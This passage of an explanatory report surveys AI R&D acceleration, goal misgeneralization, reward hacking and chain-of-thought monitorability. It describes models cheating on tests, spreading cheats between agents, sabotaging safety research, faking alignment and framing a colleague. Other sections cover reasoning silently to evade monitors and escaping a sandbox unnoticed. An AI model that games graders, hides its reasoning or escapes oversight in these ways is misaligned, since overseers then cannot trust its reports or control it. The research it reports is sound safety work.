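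METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's progress without that help would be about 1.2 times the old pace instead of 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors besides AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic had credited people with the large jump in capability at Mythos Preview, a model it described in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that these people made the advances without significant help from AI, and as acknowledging that it could substantiate this only weakly in public.

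Readers can't check METR's central judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this conclusion is among those that depend most on the redacted evidence.

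Outside review added to Anthropic's own account. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the report, Anthropic estimated a factor just below two and considered a higher one plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

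Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a much smaller speed-up for 2026, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. He also quotes the commentator Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

A doubled pace is good evidence that AI now helps with research, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. Any company that starts using capable agents should see some acceleration, whether or not it lasts. Suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so that r is 0.5. If AI raises research effort fourfold, progress immediately becomes 4^0.5, or 2, times as fast. If effort then rises in proportion to software quality, A, the growth rate falls as A^(−0.5) and is back to its original level by the time the software is four times as good.

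### What would change a forecast

The most informative period will come after agents are doing most of a company's research. If progress keeps accelerating once their share of the work has stopped rising, r is probably above 1, unless faster growth in the supply of compute explains the acceleration. If the pace levels off or falls, the current acceleration looks more like a one-time gain. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to capability data, including a straight line, a line with one bend and an exponential. A one-time gain would fit a single bend well, but not a curve that keeps steepening through several generations of models. A slowdown would be ambiguous if companies had meanwhile adopted one of the current proposals to pace development.

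Repeating the improver test with competent agents and many more runs would give a more direct answer. If a newer agent reliably beat its predecessor, that would be evidence that strategies are a renewable source of progress. A well-powered test that found no difference would count against this idea, even if the newer agent was much better at mathematics.

A company could also test how much research progress depends on compute by randomly assigning different compute budgets to its research teams and counting the improvements each team finds. If teams with a quarter of the compute found nearly as many improvements, fixed hardware would limit progress less than critics of Eth and Davidson suppose. The result would be more convincing if the improvements also worked in full-size models.

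Among the figures companies already report, success on longer tasks and on choosing research directions deserves more weight than the amount of code or the number of agents. If agents began to drop failing plans without being told to, that would remove one of the clearest obstacles in the post-training experiments. It would also help forecasters if Anthropic released the withheld estimates of algorithmic progress, or if METR found a similar acceleration at other companies.

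METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A model that already solves 95% of a test can gain only five more points however much it improves, so a forecaster who relies on such scores could mistake the test's upper limit for the end of the acceleration.

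## Why a fixed objective does not fix the strategies learned

Forecasts of AI progress concern how much future systems will be able to do. How those systems will behave is a separate question, and developers can't settle it just by keeping the training objective the same. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Reward scores outcomes. A program that checks final answers gives the same point to every route to the right one.
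2. Many strategies earn the same reward in training.
3. Some of those strategies lead to different behavior in new situations.

The objective is an average over the training problems, so two policies that act alike on those problems get the same score, however much they differ on other problems. Which one a model learns may depend on which is easier to learn, or on what the model learned before.

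### A coin at the end of the level

A simple video game shows how this can happen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, where it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

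This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Language models can make the same mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to the biased training questions was option A, and the model learned to choose by position instead of content, even though all the training data was factually correct.

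### Learned optimization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already described how a more capable system might come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. A learning algorithm searches through possible weights for a network that scores well. It may find a network that itself searches, for example by comparing plans and picking the best. The standard the network uses to compare plans is its learned objective. Developers don't write this objective, and training only pushes it toward whatever produces high scores on the training problems.

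"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns a point for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent might learn to plan routes to doors or to plan routes to red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would plan just as well but end up at the furniture.

Later evidence supports the idea that networks can learn to search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in planning procedure, but it formed plans internally, and its actions changed when the researchers altered those plans. This doesn't show that the agent had an objective different from its reward.

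The evidence for language models is less clear. Some contain information that would be useful for planning, but *Where's the Plan?* (2026) points out that finding such information doesn't show that the model uses it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and that its predictions draw most on recent computation. So it is uncertain whether language models have learned objectives in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

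The three premises don't require them to. The CoinRun agent may have had only a habit of moving right, and it still missed the coin.

### Objections to the premises

Developers can reward conduct as well as correct answers. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). But a grader can score only the conduct it observes, so a model that is honest because it expects a reward for honesty gets the same reward as one that would be honest anyway.

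More varied training can also separate strategies that used to earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Suppose an agent that always goes right happens to hit the coin in half of those levels. It averages 9.9 points, while an agent that goes for the coin averages 10, so training can favor going for the coin.

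Another objective could make that difference much larger. The always-right agent's average is only 0.1 points below the maximum, but it falls short by all 10 on a level where it misses the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximizing average reward can leave goal misgeneralization in place, whereas approximately minimizing the largest expected shortfall can't. Current training methods based on this idea were more robust in experiments, though they didn't always find the policies required by the theory.

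Both remedies need training situations in which the unintended strategy earns less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. There may be no situations in which this strategy earns less, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full marks however varied the training is.

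A third objection is that developers may be able to predict how a model will behave in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that they had not had to choose between in training. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object one score per agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. A simple model of the training process could also predict the preferences. Similarly, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning teaches a language model to give unsafe medical advice, the amount of unsafe advice it gives about home repairs follows a regular pattern.

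Predicting an agent's preferences would be very useful, but Brown and Young needed the agent's whole training history to do it. Knowing the current objective was not enough, because preferences from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences substantially. Their agents were also small and had at most two stages of training, whereas frontier models go through many more.

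### From restating the problem to studying the grader

An agent can keep using a strategy in situations where it no longer helps. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent learned the sensible subgoal of collecting them. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worth nothing.

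Reformulation can go wrong more seriously when the new problem has solutions that don't solve the original. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and it restates the task as "write a function that passes the tests." The restatement is harmless if the tests cover every case that matters, because both problems then have the same correct answers. But if the tests use only three lists, a function that recognizes those lists and returns stored results also solves the new problem, and it becomes useful to find out which lists the tests use. Pólya warned that careless restatements can introduce false solutions, and here the grader accepts them.

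Such a solution is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The sorting example has a gap in its reward, unlike CoinRun, where the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong goal.

Asking what the grader checks helps on almost any graded task, so one would expect training to make it more common. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that this happened during part of the training of its reasoning model o3. The model reasoned more and more about how it was graded or overseen, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. On tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), it mentioned that it might be in such a test in 20.6% of attempts, up from 2%, although it had not trained on tests of that kind.

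OpenAI doesn't consider this reasoning harmful in itself, just as it isn't cheating for a student to ask what an exam will cover. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare in this part of the training. But the model's good behavior could come to depend on its prediction of what the grader will reward.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for that dependence in versions of o3 from before its safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. They then gave the copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

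| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Most of the effect came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty, since the model broke its promise about as often after reading the other documents as it had before reading any. This is somewhat encouraging because the model could readily keep its promise, but its honesty depended on the reward. The released o3 had further training and may behave differently.

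A model's starting habits also affect whether it exploits a flawed reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a trace of cheating examples in fine-tuning was enough to make otherwise robust models cheat during later reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning is similarly sensitive to useful starting habits, such as checking and backtracking.

Agents have also shown interest in the grader outside experiments designed to study this. METR found that agents' most common reason for joining the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face was to learn how their evaluation was scored (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

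Cheating can badly distort estimates of a model's ability. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. The technology news site eWEEK reported in July 2026 that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

Learning to fool coding tests can change how a model behaves outside coding. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its coding environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned (summarized in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny 2026). Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many other kinds.

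Jose and Stastny at Redwood Research reproduced the effect with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about two ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Models that never learned to cheat did not get worse.

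Two changes to training reduced the spread:

- Fixing the flaws in the environment meant that the models had no cheating to learn.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, a method called inoculation prompting, left it cheating on the coding problems but about as well behaved elsewhere as models that never cheated.

Inoculation prompting may work because a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, rather than practising disobedience as it would be if its instructions forbade cheating.

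Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model this lesson in advance, by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it was more misaligned in every run than any model that had learned to do so without the documents. The views a model expresses in conversation are evidently a poor guide to how later training will change it.

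Cheating does not always spread into broader misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models and got consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). One small model framed its colleague in 65% of attempts but averaged only 12.8% across all the misalignment tests. The largest model changed very little in the version where the prompt described the cheats. Jose and Stastny note that this team also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on its o3 versions and found no misalignment, but those versions had rarely cheated successfully.

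Mitigations can also hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

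Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Prompts that resembled the inoculating one could trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when models were trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Those conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, but the experiments did not test reinforcement learning itself.

### Cheating learned from teammates

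Agents can also pick up cheating without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance and leaving the models' weights unchanged. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tricks to get past the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

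When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put the same kind of agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because cheats were more likely to appear in the record on problems where many agents were inclined to cheat anyway. A later experiment avoided this bias by directly varying the number of accepted cheats in the record.

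| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The jump probably happened because an accepted cheat both suggests that cheating is permitted and shows the agent a method that works where every honest solution fails. Permission mattered, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. For those agents, the record worked much like a strategy note, describing a method they could still use despite the rejection.

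After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabeled, but 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

The habit carried over to new problems in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. It mostly faded when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, and 39% cheated, compared with 32%. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

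### Good habits and stable objectives

If bad habits can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned them, good ones might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared their model, which had practised beneficial traits in 5% of its reinforcement learning, with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. Their model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did worse by a statistically significant margin on three tests.

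A narrower experiment gives stronger evidence of transfer. When the special conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, a large gain, though it still cheated often. A model that has learned to please graders might also do well on some of these tests. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning inevitably makes models less trustworthy.

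A fixed objective also makes a system easier to audit. People can judge each new version of a model by the same standard. They can also check the reward function for loopholes and close any they find, as Simonds and Yoshiyama did with LADDER's checker. Auditing is harder when the model helps set the standard, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiment. If a system can rewrite its objective, its score may rise because it has become better at the task or because it has adopted an easier standard, and an auditor has to work out which after every change.

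## Monitoring and limiting capability that comes from strategies

A developer who has closed every loophole in the reward still doesn't know which strategies the model learned from it. Overseers can look for those strategies directly, or test and limit the resulting capability.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute wants monitors to catch, among other things, a system pursuing an unsanctioned strategy. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the system's actions, its chain of thought or both.

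### Why written reasoning can reveal a strategy

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. What it writes tends to show its strategy. For example, if a test of sorting uses three lists, a model that plans to recognize those lists instead of sorting them will probably mention them.

Reinforcement learning that grades only the answer also gives the model no direct reason to disguise its written reasoning. Reading that reasoning has become OpenAI's main way of checking how its models behave in new situations, according to *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. When it released o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to shape its content through training.

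Early tests supported the approach. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, didn't seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. It also reports that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly while being easier to monitor, though each answer takes more computation.

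In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group from many organizations, had already warned that the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### Thinking without writing, and writing without revealing

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can miss a strategy because the model worked it out silently, or because the model wrote plenty but left the strategy out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, uses one proxy for each problem:

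- No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without any written reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought.)
- CoT controllability is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains.

Base models that predicted text better (had lower perplexity) were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase controllability, a model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, and a model that can hide something on request may never do so unprompted. Still, the company concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

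Results on controllability had looked much more reassuring in March. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) describes tests in which models solved problems while trying to obey a rule about their reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome." Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought and 61.9% of the time in its final outputs. Control increased with model size and decreased with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI called the result good in the title of its own article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

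In March, more reinforcement learning was associated with less control, but in November OpenAI found that it could produce more control. Both findings could be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. A checker that grades only a final number ignores how the model words its reasoning. But modern models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and Pachocki points out that developers have to supervise many of those interactions. A model that learns to control its wording in messages might do the same in its reasoning.

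### What AISI found before release

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their developers release them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

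In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. This fits a September report, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), in which safety researchers thought Astra reasoned less in visible text. Times for mathematics problems don't translate directly to other kinds of planning. But a person needs far less than 40 minutes to think of passing a weak test by returning stored results, and a model might now think of it without showing this in its visible text.

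In another test, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models omit content without being told to.

A third experiment tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, without alerting a monitor that sees only their actions. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models stayed below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32% on the same measure.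 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The last result matters because overseers might hope to rely on monitoring actions when the written reasoning becomes less informative. Action monitors seem to work when a strategy takes many unusual steps but fail when a capable model finds a short route. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

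### Reasoning that doesn't produce the answer

Even when a model writes out a full chain of thought, its answer may not depend on that reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers of small Qwen models depended on their chains of thought, before and after RL with verifiable rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle.

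They cut each chain of thought off after k of its T tokens and made the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer at that point, and p_T its probability after the whole chain. The causal importance of the reasoning is then

(1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every possible cut and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If a model gives its answer a 95% probability before it has written anything and 96% at the end, the score is close to zero. The text then works more like a justification than a method.

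A second score, sufficiency, measures whether a reader can follow the reasoning without seeing the question. The researchers removed the answer from the chain of thought and had GPT-4o-mini work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The researchers also trained models to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended up low, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. A chain of thought therefore seems most trustworthy when the model couldn't have solved the problem without it, and the AISI mathematics results suggest that there are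 fewer such problems with each generation of models.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For eight tasks where the reasoning had become nearly useless, they first fine-tuned the model on explanations written by o3-mini, without the answers. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. The other remedy was to add one of the scores to the reward:

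reward = correctness + α × sufficiency

With α set to 1, the reasoning became clearer and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the improvement held up under a stricter score that removes such repetition. However, the largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, and puzzles give a model little incentive to conceal anything.

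### Rewarding informative reasoning

Any reward for the reasoning itself conflicts with OpenAI's rule against optimizing it directly. If a monitor's verdict counts toward the reward, the model can get a higher reward by writing reasoning that satisfies the monitor, regardless of what the model is doing.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that involves no monitor and no labels. It pays for chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output. For a chain of thought C and output Y, the mutual information is

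I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left after reading the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's replies to some kind of request are unsafe. A reader who knows only that has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the next reply will be safe. If the chain of thought lets the reader predict this with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits.

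Bakker, Anwar and two co-authors tested an extra stage of training with this reward on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning hard to monitor. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, one had learned to evade a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on invented documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, both monitors and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) became better at predicting unsafe replies.

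This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can repair some of the harm other training does. But a chain of thought can predict an output without explaining it. A model that wrote only "I will refuse" before every refusal would get a very high information score, but a reader would learn nothing about how it decided to refuse. For identifying a strategy, the information score is less useful than the finding that the reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer.

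### Notes can be read, weights have to be probed

It matters a great deal to an overseer where a strategy is stored.

| Place | What an overseer can inspect | How to remove a strategy | Whether it can change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy notes | The text of each note | Delete the note | Yes, after any task |
| The program around the model | The code | Edit the code | Yes, whenever a person or agent edits it |
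| The model's weights | Behavior, written reasoning and internal activity | Retrain the model, then test whether that worked | Only through more training |

Notes look like the better option for oversight, but there can be too many to read. At one minute each, the 93,000 cards in Zhao and colleagues' library would take 1,550 hours to read. Reading a note also doesn't always show how it will affect the agent. A better test is to remove the note and run the agent again, which is how researchers caught a note that kept a shopping agent clicking "next."

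Because an agent's notes change, an inspection on the day of release soon goes out of date. A developer can save every version so that investigators can later see which notes an agent had when it did something wrong. That record becomes less useful if the developer trains the notes into the weights and deletes the originals, since the strategy then remains in the model without a readable copy.

Weights, by contrast, stay the same until someone trains the model again, so a test result remains valid for the same weights in the same setting. But finding a particular strategy in them is much harder. Venhoff and colleagues offer one starting point. In their steering experiments, they used a model's internal activity to group its reasoning into a few habits, such as checking a result. An overseer could use such categories to see whether training had made a habit more common.

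However, Venhoff and colleagues sorted sentences that the models had written, so their method would miss a strategy that a model never writes down. Any method for finding unwritten strategies also needs to test cause and effect, because internal activity may contain a plan that the model doesn't use. Researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behavior changes, as they did with the Sokoban agent. Pachocki wants to combine written and internal evidence by training monitors that read a chain of thought and have direct access to the network's internals.

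### What compute thresholds and release tests miss

Models can gain a lot from strategies while using very little training compute, so limits on training compute may miss these gains. Such limits are still attractive because governments and companies could apply them without identifying the strategies behind a capability, and because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training.

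Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would still be based on training compute rather than capability. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model, then 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning that raises its success on some dangerous task from 10% to 50%. The reinforcement learning adds only about 1% to the training total. If users then give the model good notes, its success can rise again with no change in that total, just as expert-written skills raised models' success on SkillsBench.

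Tests before release measure capability more directly, but only for one combination of weights, notes, software and number of attempts. They can also miss a strategy that the model uses rarely. If a strategy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. A million users who each try once would see it succeed about a thousand times. A single success can be enough for an agent to write a note that makes the strategy routine.

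A tester can reduce these errors by giving the model the best available notes and tools, having it attempt the most dangerous tasks many times, and repeating the tests as the notes grow. These steps don't help if the harm comes before the test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation.

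### A limit on perplexity

In November, OpenAI proposed measuring base models by what they have learned instead of what they cost to train. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

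The figures are logarithms of perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. OpenAI tests its base models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main points on the scale. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−loss), assuming natural logarithms.

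| Model or event | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Groundbreaking results in mathematics begin | about 0.76 | 47% |
| OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

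In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki explains that he wants limits because he expects that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he doesn't think any company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He considers the need for defenses against other AI systems the strongest argument for building smarter models quickly, but rejects it as an excuse for recklessness. He thinks a company has to direct its research toward recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier, and OpenAI does so for that reason. An agreement would ease that pressure by holding competitors to the same limits.

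In that essay, he wanted mandatory safety bars that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that outside checks are missing from his November essay and from the one Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published eight days later.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a measure of capability. If a better algorithm lets a company train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the operations, compute falls by 90% but perplexity stays the same. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity for this reason, since efficiency gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, when they can still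 decide not to turn the base model into a capable agent.

Deciding where to set the limits is much harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

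The first drawback is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The figures come from The Rupture Brief, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | nearly the same | 142.5 |
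| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Some of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 may come from o3 having more time to think on each question, rather than from reasoning strategies. But a fixed base model can make this kind of gain by learning to use what it already knows, and perplexity can't measure it.

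A forecaster who watched only OpenAI's perplexity would have seen a plateau for nearly three years. Mowshowitz points out that the company's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of its progress in that time came after pretraining. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

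Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. For example, it might leave certain kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them afterward, so that the base model does badly on the test but the finished model is just as capable. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because each company tests on its own code and models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. If a neutral evaluator tested every company's models on the same secret text, the scores would be comparable, but a company could still weaken its base model on purpose.

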